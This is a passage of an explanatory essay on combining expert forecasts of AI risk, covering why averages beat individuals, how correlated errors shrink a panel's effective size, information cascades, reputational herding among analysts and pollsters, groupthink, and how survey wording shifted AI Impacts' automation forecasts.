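# Combining expert judgements on AI risk and guarding against herding

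## What expert judgements on AI risk are, and why independence matters

Expert judgements on AI risk are estimates by researchers, forecasters and other specialists of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm, when it might do so and which harms matter most. These estimates are usually numerical, and funders and governments use them to decide what to pay for and what to regulate. Since individual answers can differ widely, whoever collects them usually combines them into a single summary, by a formula or through a structured discussion. This is called aggregation. The summary's value depends on how good the experts are and on how independently they reached their answers, which is easier to overlook.

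The questions come in several forms. Some ask for the probability of a catastrophe by a given date, such as the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity before 2100. Questions about AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability) often ask for a distribution. The respondent gives the years by which she thinks there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI can do every job a human can do, and she may reserve some probability for "never". Other surveys list harms, such as automated fraud or engineered pandemics, and ask people to rate the severity of each on a scale or to rank them. A ranking doesn't show how far apart the harms are, so a respondent who thinks the top harm is a thousand times worse than the next gives the same ranking as one who thinks it is slightly worse.

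Future events can settle only some of these questions. AI will either cause a catastrophe by 2100 or it won't, but a ranking of harms depends partly on the values of the person ranking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes the same distinction for group decisions in general, noting that a group can be accurate only where some external standard makes its decision correct or incorrect. The arithmetic of averaging therefore applies to probabilities and dates, but to ratings and rankings only to the extent that they rest on predictions.

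People rely on expert judgements of AI risk because they have nothing better. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Winkler, 1999) notes that experts matter in risk analysis because "hard data" on many important uncertainties are limited. AI could be compared with earlier technologies or industrial accidents, but much of the experts' disagreement is about which comparison class it belongs to. An expert's number is therefore mostly a summary of arguments. If a hundred experts give similar numbers, their agreement is stronger evidence if each weighed the arguments independently than if only a handful did.

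### Why an average can beat the people in it

Suppose several people guess a quantity. The following identity always holds for the squared error of their average:

(average guess − truth)² = average of (each guess − truth)² − average of (each guess − average guess)²

The squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their spread, measured as the average squared distance from the average guess. For example, if the guesses are 10, 20 and 60 and the truth is 40, the average guess is 30 and its squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 900, 400 and 400, which average 566.7. The squared distances from the average guess are 400, 100 and 900, which average 466.7, and subtracting this from 566.7 gives 100.

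*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) sets out the proof, which takes a few lines. Each person's error is the error of the average plus that person's difference from the average. Squaring this and averaging over people eliminates the cross term, because differences from an average sum to zero. The identity also holds for probabilities. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) and states it for yes-or-no questions, where the truth is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

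Suppose instead that the three guessers talk beforehand and all adopt one person's number. If each is equally likely to be copied, the group's expected squared error is 566.7, because there is no longer any spread to subtract. If they all converge on 30 instead, the squared error stays at 100, but an onlooker would see three people agreeing on a wrong number and might well think it was established.

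Spread does not by itself make an average more accurate. If the guess of 60 changes to 120, the average becomes 50, which again misses by 10. The spread grows more than fivefold, to 2,466.7, but the average individual error grows by exactly as much. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012) point out in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* that no amount of diversity helps a group that is completely ignorant of the matter, or one whose opinions are diverse but heavily skewed. Errors that point in different directions do help. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) cites Hogarth's 1978 result that the performance of averaging depends on both a panel's expertise and the independence of its members' errors, so a less expert panel can beat a more expert one whose members err together.

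### Voting, and what independence requires

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, covers a majority vote between two answers in which every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and each voter's being right is statistically independent of the others'. Under those conditions, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right (counting only odd numbers of voters, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

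A secret ballot stops jurors from copying one another, but that is not enough to satisfy the independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the judgements of people who never influence one another still have common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods, or even the same noisy room. If one juror errs, that is some reason to suspect that the evidence was misleading, and hence that the other jurors erred as well.

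One can try to rescue the theorem by holding the shared causes fixed, since the differences that remain between voters, given the same evidence and background assumptions, may well be independent. But sometimes the evidence is misleading. Each voter is then more likely to be wrong than right, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Across many varied questions, a group of competent people will mostly have evidence that doesn't mislead them. But a question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century comes up only once, with one body of evidence, and the experts could agree almost completely without any of them being able to tell whether that evidence is misleading.

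Even modest dependence between advisers makes their unanimous agreement less reliable. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million questions. The paper also simulates advisers whose verdicts depend on underlying normal variables. When those variables have a correlation of 0.2, all 14 advisers are wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and at a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not tell whether a unanimous group was right or wrong.

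### How many experts a panel is worth

For averages there is a simple measure of what dependence costs. Suppose that the errors of n experts all have the same variance v, and that every pair of experts has the same correlation r. The variance of their average is then v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m fully independent experts would have a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judgements:

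effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 experts and r = 0.3, this is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3. Adding more experts never raises the figure above 1/r.

| Experts asked | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that when sources' errors are jointly distributed, the limits on the precision and value of their information "tend to be remarkably low".

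Correlations of this size occur in practice. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 40 panels, with 698 experts in total, who had forecast quantities that later became known. He looked at where each true value fell within each expert's stated distribution, and found a mean correlation between experts of 0.39. By the formula, that would limit a panel to the equivalent of roughly 2.6 independent judgements, though real experts don't all correlate equally, so this is only a rough guide. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, mentions earlier research that put the average correlation between managers' sales forecasts at 0.6. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2026) found that, among professional economists, adding forecasters beyond five to ten brings little further gain. Nobody can yet measure these correlations directly for forecasts of AI catastrophes, because calculating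 how far errors correlate requires knowing the outcomes.

The effective number applies to averages and can mislead about votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose that with probability 0.3 everybody copies one common vote, and that otherwise everybody votes independently. Every pair of voters then has a correlation of 0.3, so the effective number cannot exceed 3.3. But in the other 70% of cases, the majority vote benefits fully from the group's size. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority of a very large group is right about 91% of the time, compared with 78% for three independent voters. Occasional copying by everyone therefore harms a vote differently from a mild common influence that is always present, even when the correlation between voters is the same.

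A more serious limitation is that the formula measures only scatter, meaning how much the average would vary if the experts' errors were drawn afresh. Averaging does not remove an error that every expert shares. Suppose 100 experts make guesses that vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, but centre on a value 15 points above the truth. Their effective number is the full 100, and their average has a standard error of just 2 points, but it will still be about 15 points too high. The usual statistical case for crowds assumes both that individual errors are uncorrelated (or negatively correlated) and that people are right on average (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2020, *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*). A panel can meet the first assumption while badly violating the second.

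### Why experts agree

Cooke found that agreement among experts did not predict how well his panels performed. The experts who agreed more with their colleagues about which values were plausible tended to be the better ones in panels whose members' stated uncertainty mostly matched the outcomes, but the worse ones in panels that were poorly calibrated as a whole. Anyone who wants to count agreement as evidence therefore has to explain it first. Among people who work on AI risk, there are at least four explanations, which can all operate at once.

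The most innocent reason experts agree is that they share evidence. They read the same papers, look at the same test results and learn the same ways of thinking about them. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled agreement between judges mathematically and found that the correlation among the cues they rely on plays a central part. Two researchers who study the same experiment can be expected to reach the same conclusion and do nothing wrong by agreeing, but it would be a mistake to count the experiment twice. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, argues that whoever combines the judgements has to allow for what the experts have in common.

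Copying is different, because the second person's estimate doesn't reflect a separate assessment of the evidence. Someone who knows little about computer security may still be right to adopt a specialist's estimate. Copying does harm when a survey treats the copied estimate as independent, or when each person in a sequence sensibly relies on earlier estimates. The sequence then becomes an information cascade, in which later agreement adds no new information.

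Social and career pressure makes people state estimates that differ from what they believe. A researcher might round her estimate up because her colleagues and funders take the danger very seriously, or down because her employer sells AI systems. The direction varies between workplaces, but it is a fault either way because the number no longer represents anyone's judgement. The workplace may be more to blame than the person.

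Selection into the field is the hardest of the four to notice, because it requires no contact between people and no dishonesty. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments carefully, and 200 of them put the chance of catastrophe at 20% while 800 put it at 2%. Their average is 5.6%. If half of the worried group goes to work on AI risk but only one in twenty of the others does, the field will have 100 people who say 20% and 40 who say 2%, and a survey of them will give an average of nearly 15%. A survey of engineers at AI companies could be biased towards low estimates for the same reason, if people who fear the technology avoid building it. The sample is biased even though nobody in it has reasoned badly, and neither anonymity nor a larger panel from the same field would fix that. However, people who stay in a field also learn more about it, so some of the gap between insiders and outsiders may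 come from knowledge rather than selection.

*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) distinguishes several notions of independence, so it is not a single property that a panel either has or lacks. Which notion applies depends on what evidence people share and how they influence one another. For AI risk, the narrower practical aim is to reduce copying and pressure, since shared evidence is unavoidable and mostly welcome.

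### Impressions, views and deference

To reduce copying, people need a way to say which part of a belief is their own. An independent impression is what a person would believe based on the arguments and evidence she has examined. It can draw on other people's reasons, but not on the mere fact that they hold a view. An all-things-considered view is what she believes after also giving weight to other people's conclusions. The two differ because of deference, which is adopting a view, wholly or partly, because someone else holds it. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the idea to a discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias, where a commenter complained that no accepted term existed for the opinion each person had before factoring in everyone else's.

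*EA Concepts* gives an example of how information is lost when people don't distinguish their own impressions from views they have already adjusted to take account of others. Aaron's impression is that there is a 60% chance of rain, and Max's is 80%. Aaron speaks first, and Max averages the two figures to get 70%. When Aaron then asks for Max's view, Max says 70%, and Aaron averages this with his own 60% to get 65%. Max's 70% already included Aaron's 60%, so Aaron counted his own opinion twice. If Max had said 80%, both would have ended at 70%.

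The effect can be drastic in a larger group. Suppose one famous researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, while nine others have independent impressions of 10%. The average of the ten impressions is 14%. If each of the nine defers halfway to the famous colleague, they will all report 30%, and the average of the reports will be 32%. The famous researcher's weight in the average rises from a tenth to more than half, and the answers lie much closer together. That researcher may deserve the extra weight, but the person combining the answers should then assign it openly by choosing a suitable pooling rule (the formula that turns several probabilities into one), which is possible only if the nine report their impressions. By contrast, someone deciding what to do with her own career or money would normally want to use her all-things-considered view.

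The line between impressions and beliefs is not perfectly sharp. In 2009, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed that people separate impressions, based on evidence they had verified themselves, from beliefs, which also include other people's impressions. The economist Robin Hanson liked the proposal but objected that indirectness comes in degrees. If one person recently looked up a fact in an encyclopedia and another dimly remembers looking it up long ago, it is unclear which of them has an impression and which has a belief. Much of what any AI researcher knows comes from results that other people produced and checked, so an impression free of all trust in others is probably impossible. Respondents can still leave out other people's answers to the survey question itself, which do the most damage to an average.

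## How herding happens, and the evidence among professional forecasters

People herd when they move their stated judgements towards other people's for reasons other than their own evidence. Two models from 1992 show how people who reason correctly and want only to be right can all repeat the same mistake.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each person also has a private tip, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first, and she goes to A. The second person can infer her tip, which cancels his own, so he relies on the 51% and goes to A too. He would have gone there whatever his tip, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position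 he was in. All 100 people eat at A, although the tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

If the second person had followed his own tip, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after her. He did the best he could for himself by joining the queue for A, but this deprived the other 98 people of his information. Banerjee calls this harm to others the "herd externality". He suspects that the same thing happens when academics choose to work on a topic because it is "hot".

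### A cascade step by step

The other model, from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), lets us calculate how often this goes wrong. Suppose researchers declare, one at a time, whether a proposed safety technique works. Beforehand, it is equally likely to work or not. Each researcher has run a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the other tests. Each hears all the earlier declarations but never sees the test results behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

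Ann speaks first and reports what her test showed. Bob can infer her result from her answer. If his own test agrees with hers, he repeats her answer, and if it conflicts, the two tests cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Ann and Bob have both said yes, and Carol's test is negative. Carol knows that Ann's test was positive and that Bob's probably was too, though he may have tested negative and tossed a coin to decide. Taking this together with her own result, she puts the chance that the technique works at about 57%, so she says yes. She would also have said yes after a positive test, so Dan, who speaks next, learns nothing from her answer and faces the same choice that she did. From Carol onwards, everybody says yes whatever their tests show, which is called an information cascade. If Ann and Bob had disagreed, Carol would have known that their tests conflicted, and the process would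 have started again with her.

Ann is right with probability 0.7. If she is, Bob gives the same answer with probability 0.85 (0.7 for a test that agrees, plus half of 0.3 for a coin toss when his test disagrees). The first two speakers are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, and the next pair starts again. Of the pairs that agree, 75.3% (0.595 / 0.79) are right, so about one sequence in four settles on the wrong answer. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten speakers is 0.21⁵, or 0.04%.

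If each private signal is right with probability p, the chance that the cascade is right is p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

| Accuracy of each private signal | Chance of a right cascade | Chance of a wrong cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 37% |
| 70% | 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 86% | 14% |
| 90% | 94% | 6% |

A cascade wastes a lot of information. Someone who collected the test results of 15 researchers and went with the majority would be wrong 5% of the time. With 99 researchers, she would be wrong about once in 60,000 times. But a researcher who only hears others' declarations raises her chance of being right from 70% to 75%, whether she is the twentieth to speak or the ten-thousandth. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of this research, shows that in this simple model people who see only one another's actions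 always get less than half of the possible gain from pooling, however accurate their signals are.

Herding does more harm when the first speaker is respected. If Ann's test is right 71% of the time and everybody else's 70%, Bob defers to her when their results conflict, instead of tossing a coin. Everyone after him defers too, so the whole sequence is only as accurate as Ann, at 71% instead of 75%. The 2021 review mentions an old remedy, which is to vote in reverse order of seniority. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, did this, and US Navy courts still use a similar order.

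The 1992 cascade paper uses journal refereeing as an example. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected a manuscript should lean towards rejecting it, since no referee judges quality perfectly. A third referee who knows of two rejections should lean further. The manuscript might end up with many rejections that rest on one or two people's reading of it.

### Why publishing the evidence prevents it

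The problem in the example is that Dan hears Carol's conclusion but doesn't see her test. Suppose instead that every researcher publishes her result along with her declaration. If Ann and Bob were both misled, Carol may still say yes, but her negative test goes on the record, as do all later results. As Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch point out, a long enough run of contrary results changes people's answers. As published results accumulate, the chance that late speakers are right approaches certainty. The declarations are the same in both versions until a cascade begins, but the group can recover from a bad start only if the results are published.

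Even a little published evidence helps, because a cascade of a million people is still based on what the first few knew. The same authors calculated what happens when each private signal is right 75% of the time and another signal of the same quality occasionally becomes public. With no public signals, 81% of sequences are in the right cascade by the thousandth person. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%.

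But a public signal can do harm if it comes before anyone has spoken and is slightly more reliable than the private ones. Ann then follows it instead of her own test, and so does everybody else, which leaves them worse off than if nobody had published anything. An early, well-publicised but mediocre estimate of AI risk could plausibly have this effect, though sufficiently strong evidence would help at any stage.

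It also helps to ask for a number instead of a yes or no. If Ann reports a 70% chance that the technique works, Bob will report 84% if his test agrees with hers and 50% if it doesn't, so Carol can recover both results exactly. A strict cascade cannot form while every answer responds to the private evidence behind it. This is somewhat reassuring about surveys of AI risk, which mostly ask for probabilities, but people round their answers. The 2021 review considers people with 70% signals who may answer only 0, 50% or 100% and are penalised by the square of their error. The first of them expects a penalty of 0.25 from the middle answer and 0.3 from following her signal, so she says 50%. Everybody after her does the same, and nobody learns anything from the answers. With very weak signals (right 51% of the time), allowing 49 answers instead of three brings no improvement. Carol also needs to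 know how much of Bob's 84% came from Ann before she can work out his result, and outside the model she usually doesn't know this.

Another solution is to stop the early speakers from hearing one another. Banerjee shows that people might all agree to this before they know their place in the queue. The early speakers would lose the benefit of other people's choices, but everyone behind them would gain several independent pieces of evidence. Stubborn people supply independent evidence even without such a rule. The 2021 review describes work by Bernardo and Welch (2001) on entrepreneurs who overrate their own information. These entrepreneurs make worse decisions for themselves, but their choices show what they know, which helps the people after them decide better.

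### Herding to protect a reputation, and exaggerating to win one

People in a cascade copy others because they are trying to be right. Forecasters also have careers to protect, which gives them another reason to copy. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modelled managers who care about how the labour market rates them. Under certain circumstances, managers in the model mimic other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information. Economists call this reputational herding. People stay close to the consensus because an error hurts their reputation more when they make it alone.

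In the model some managers are smart, so their signals are informative, and others are dumb and receive noise. No manager knows which sort she is. Employers watch the decisions and the outcome and then revise their opinion of each manager. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers' signals tend to agree with one another even when they are wrong, and a small example shows why this matters. Suppose half of all economic forecasters are competent. The competent ones all read the same indicator, which is right 80% of the time, while the others in effect toss coins. Growth and recession are equally likely beforehand. Ann has forecast growth, and Bob's own reading points to recession. If employers take both forecasts at face value, Bayes' rule gives the probability that they will then assign to Bob's being competent:

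| Bob's forecast | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, like Ann's | 65% | 46% |
| Recession, unlike Ann's | 53% | 13% |

Ann's forecast and Bob's reading cancel out, so he thinks either outcome is equally likely. He can expect employers to be, on average, about 56% confident in him if he agrees with Ann and 33% if he doesn't. Employers may realise that anyone in Bob's position would agree with Ann. They would then learn nothing from his agreement and stay at the 50% they started with, which is still higher than 33%.

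Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that reputational herding can occur without this correlation between competent people's errors, which Scharfstein and Stein had thought necessary. Suppose competent forecasters' signals are independent. In the symmetrical version of the model, employers then care only about whether Bob's forecast comes true, so he announces whichever outcome he thinks is likelier. If the odds beforehand were exactly even, Ann's forecast and his own contrary signal leave him at 50%, and he has no reason to misreport. But if the odds leaned even slightly towards growth, he still thinks growth is likelier and repeats Ann's forecast. Scharfstein and Stein's claim therefore held only because they assumed exactly even odds. In a long enough sequence of forecasters with independent signals, reputational herding eventually sets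 in whatever the starting odds.

This means herding can arise more easily than the 1990 paper suggested. It is also harder to recognise, because a forecaster protecting her reputation can give exactly the same answers as one who sincerely defers to earlier forecasts in an information cascade.

Career incentives can also push forecasters apart. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares two situations. In the first, a market judges forecasters' talent from their forecasts and the outcome. If the market expects honest reports, forecasters shade theirs towards what everyone already believed. Once the market allows for this, the shading disappears but the forecasts become vague. In the second, forecasters compete in a contest that only the most accurate wins. Someone who forecasts 2% growth along with a hundred rivals will rarely be the sole winner, but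 someone who forecasts 3.5% will have few rivals if growth turns out unexpectedly high. Forecasters in such contests therefore exaggerate how far they differ from the rest. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests and bias in a single model, which is sensible because one forecaster may face all three pressures at once.

The spread of answers in a survey is a poor guide to how much people really disagree, because herding narrows it and exaggeration widens it.

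### Stock analysts and economists

Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) give a useful test for herding. An investor herds if she would have made an investment without knowing what others had decided, but drops it when she finds that they decided against it (or the reverse). Investors who react in the same way to the same news are not herding. The test is hard to apply because nobody observes what the investor would have done without knowing others' decisions.

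Experimenters can avoid this problem by handing out the private information themselves. In experiments by Alevy, Haigh and List (2007), cited in the 2021 review, some financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals. Researchers who study real forecasts have had to use less direct methods.

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, compared inexperienced and experienced US stock analysts, using their forecasts of company earnings from 1983 to 1996. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. Consistent with these incentives, inexperienced analysts stayed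 closer to the consensus, were slower to issue forecasts and revised them more often. Shared information alone would not explain this, because both groups read the same company reports. However, an inexperienced analyst may have less information of her own and be right to rely more on other people's, so the comparison doesn't settle why she stays close to the consensus. The job losses are better evidence of career pressure, because they show that dissent itself put inexperienced analysts' jobs at greater risk.

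Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found a similar pattern among economists in *Business Week*'s annual survey of forecasts. As forecasters grew older and more established, their forecasts moved further from those of their colleagues and became less accurate. Shared information does not explain why forecasters moved further from their colleagues with age, because everyone in the survey was forecasting the same economy in the same year. But it is unclear whether the younger forecasters were hiding their real opinions or the older ones were exaggerating theirs. The older forecasters' lower accuracy fits exaggeration at least as well.

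Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who Herds?*, devised a test for herding. Suppose the consensus forecast of a company's earnings is $1.00 a share, but an analyst's own information leads her to think earnings are equally likely to be above or below $1.10. If she publishes $1.10, earnings will fall short of her forecast about half the time. If she herds and publishes $1.05, earnings will beat her forecast more than half the time. If she exaggerates and publishes $1.20, they will fall short more than half the time. For forecasts below the consensus, the pattern is reversed. The paper averages the two cases because a general slump, or a habit of optimism among analysts, makes forecasts above the consensus look exaggerated and those below it look herded, and averaging largely cancels these effects.

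The test measures whether the outcome tends to fall on the consensus side of a forecast or on the far side. It doesn't depend on how similar the forecasts are, so it works even when analysts share most of their information. Bernhardt and his co-authors found the reverse of herding, with analysts systematically moving further from the consensus than their own information justified.

This finding is compatible with that of Hong and his co-authors, because junior analysts can deviate less than senior ones while both deviate too much. Hong and his co-authors compare analysts with each other, while this study compares them with what an honest forecaster would have said. The second comparison is more useful for correcting a biased average, but it needs a very large number of outcomes.

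Copying is sometimes sensible. Dambanemuya, Wachs and Horvát (2023), in *Understanding (Ir)rational Herding Online*, studied 27,624 loans that 51,612 lenders funded on the website Prosper between 2005 and 2008. Lenders could see the most recent contributions to each loan, and the researchers measured herding by how similar successive contributions were in size. They judged each lender's record by the share of their earlier loans that had been repaid. Herding alone did not determine how a loan turned out, but loans tended to do better when the herd followed lenders with good records than when it followed lenders with poor ones. This is what one would expect if some people know more than others, although the lenders were amateurs and the measure does not fully separate imitation from a common reaction to the same borrower.

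### Pollsters and physicists

Opinion polls offer an unusually clean test of herding, because sampling theory sets a minimum for how much they should differ. A random sample of 1,000 voters measures a party's share with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If a set of polls varies much less than this, shared information can't explain it, because even perfectly informed pollsters using identical methods would reach different people.

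Before the 2019 Australian federal election, polls repeatedly gave Labor 51% or 52% of the vote after counting voters' preferences between the two main parties, but Labor lost. Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics, calculated in *The Guardian* that the odds against 16 polls agreeing so closely were greater than 100,000 to 1. A rough check supports his calculation. If Labor's true support had been 51.5%, a random sample of 1,000 voters would have given a rounded figure of 51% or 52% a little less than half the time, and 16 samples in a row would have done so about once in 160,000 attempts.

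Pollsters weight their respondents, for example so that the right proportion voted for each party last time, and this can legitimately make real polls vary less than simple random samples would. It is therefore hard to say exactly how much clustering is too much. However, at least one polling company has openly admitted withholding a result because it looked too far out of line. On the eve of the 2015 British general election, when published polls had the two main parties about level, Survation found the Conservatives on 37% and Labour on 31%. The company's head decided not to publish the poll, and the Conservatives won by almost exactly that margin.

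An official inquiry by Sturgis and colleagues (2016) concluded that unrepresentative samples were the main cause of the British polling failure, but it could not rule out herding. So copying probably didn't create the error, but it removed the odd results that might have alerted people to it, and the polls' close agreement made the mistaken result look certain.

Physics has a longer record of the same problem. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared historical measurements and recommended values of constants such as the speed of light with later, far more precise ones. The stated uncertainties were consistently too small. In 1941, for instance, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, so his error was four times his stated uncertainty, although he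 had combined careful work by several laboratories.

Henrion and Fischhoff's comparison doesn't separate overconfidence from copying. Each laboratory may have underestimated its own systematic errors independently, or several may have used methods with the same flaw. Copying could also happen indirectly, because experimenters who get a surprising result look hard for mistakes, while those who get the expected one stop looking. Richard Feynman told a story of this kind in his 1974 lecture *Cargo Cult Science*, about measurements of the electron's charge that moved gradually away from Robert Millikan's original figure over many years instead of jumping to the right one. Many physicists now guard against this by hiding the result from themselves until they have finished checking the analysis. A researcher estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe can do the same thing as those experimenters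 without consulting anybody, if she keeps revising her assumptions until the answer looks respectable.

### Groupthink and its critics

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis blamed bad collective judgement on the wish to belong. He argued that members of a cohesive group suppress their doubts to keep agreement, especially when the group is isolated and under stress and its leader states his preference early. The symptoms he listed include self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, pressure on dissenters, and members who act as "mindguards" by shielding the leader from unwelcome opinions.

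Janis drew this from case studies of American policy, including the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the escalation of the Vietnam War. The Bay of Pigs fits the idea best. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, opposed the invasion in private memos but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had told him not to push his objections any further. Janis contrasted these cases with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which many of the same people handled much better after the president began staying away from some meetings and encouraging his advisers to challenge one another.

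Janis's case studies are vivid but weak evidence. He knew which decisions had ended badly before he looked for the symptoms, and a historian who searches the records of any failure will probably find somebody who kept quiet. To show that suppressed doubts cause failures, researchers would also have to count how often groups suppress doubts and succeed. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, reviewed the research and found little support for the full model, and much of that support came from retrospective cases like Janis's.

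Tests of the model's separate parts have given the least support to its central idea, that cohesion leads to groupthink. Flowers (1977) gave teams a crisis to solve and varied how well the members knew one another and how their leader behaved. Teams whose leaders encouraged open discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but cohesion made no significant difference. Tetlock and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing Political Group Dynamics*, coded historians' accounts of real decisions, including those that Janis had used. They largely agreed with him about which groups had shown groupthink, but found that faults in a group's structure and procedures predicted it and that cohesion and stress did not.

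Friendship and a shared mission are therefore poor reasons to dismiss the AI-safety community's estimates as groupthink, as critics sometimes do. People who trust each other may find it easier to disagree. More informative questions are who speaks first at a meeting, whether anyone has collected opinions beforehand and what happens to people who object. These parts of Janis's account have better evidence, and they also fit the cascade model, in which people follow an early, authoritative opinion even when they are strangers.

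### What AI-risk forecasting shares with these fields

People who forecast AI risk have much in common with analysts and economists. They read the same reports, they can see what prominent colleagues think, and their jobs depend partly on other people's opinion of their judgement. They also have reasons to exaggerate, since a startling number attracts more attention than another moderate one. The cascade model fits them only loosely because it assumes that each person speaks once, in a fixed order, whereas researchers talk repeatedly, change their minds and often publish their arguments. These exchanges can bring in new evidence, but a researcher may also mistake her own estimate for independent confirmation when colleagues repeat it back to her.

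The biggest difference between these forecasters and those who forecast AI risk is how soon they can find out who was right. Companies report earnings every quarter, economists learn last year's growth within months, and pollsters can check their polls against election results. Even Birge's value for the speed of light was corrected within about a decade. A forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 could go unresolved for the rest of the forecaster's life, and if the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to check the forecast.

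Slow feedback makes herding harder to detect. Bernhardt and his co-authors could test for it because they had thousands of earnings announcements to compare with the forecasts. Polls can be tested because their spread can be compared with a known sampling error, but no formula gives the spread that honest estimates of AI catastrophe should have. People also cannot choose whom to copy, as the more successful lenders on Prosper did, because nobody has a record of forecasting such catastrophes.

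It probably also strengthens the temptation to herd. In the earlier example, if Bob dissented from Ann and proved right, employers' confidence that he was competent rose from 50% to 53%. If they never learn the outcome, they can judge him only by whether he agreed with her. Under the same assumptions, their confidence would then be 60% if he agreed and 33% if he dissented. A contest for accuracy can't reward exaggeration if nobody can tell who was most accurate, although a contest for attention still can.

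Some questions about AI resolve quickly, such as whether a model will reach a given score on a benchmark by next June. Researchers could run the analysts' test on forecasts of these questions, given enough of them. A good result would be only mildly reassuring about the same people's longer forecasts, because prompt feedback may be what keeps forecasters honest on the short ones. Long-run questions have no outcomes to check against yet, so researchers have to test for herding by comparing what people say in different circumstances, such as in private and in public.

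## Choosing the panel and collecting first judgements privately

To compare what experts say in private with what they say in public, someone has to collect the private answers first. The value of those answers depends on earlier choices about which event the question describes, who counts as an expert, and how to persuade those people to take part. Regulators have mostly left these choices open. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods of estimating risk but doesn't define them, and that there is no consensus on what they are.

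### Defining the event

The best evidence on how much wording matters comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others, chosen at random, when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, 69 years later. The two dates should be nearly the same, because occupations consist of tasks, and once machines outdo people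 at every task, they should outdo them at every occupation too.

It isn't clear why the two versions of the question got such different answers. People who got the occupations version considered several particular jobs first, which may have reminded them of difficulties that "every task" doesn't bring to mind. "Full automation of labour" also sounds like a social upheaval, although respondents were asked to consider what would be feasible, not what anyone would adopt. Writers can quote either 2047 or 2116 from the same survey, depending on how close they want AI to seem.

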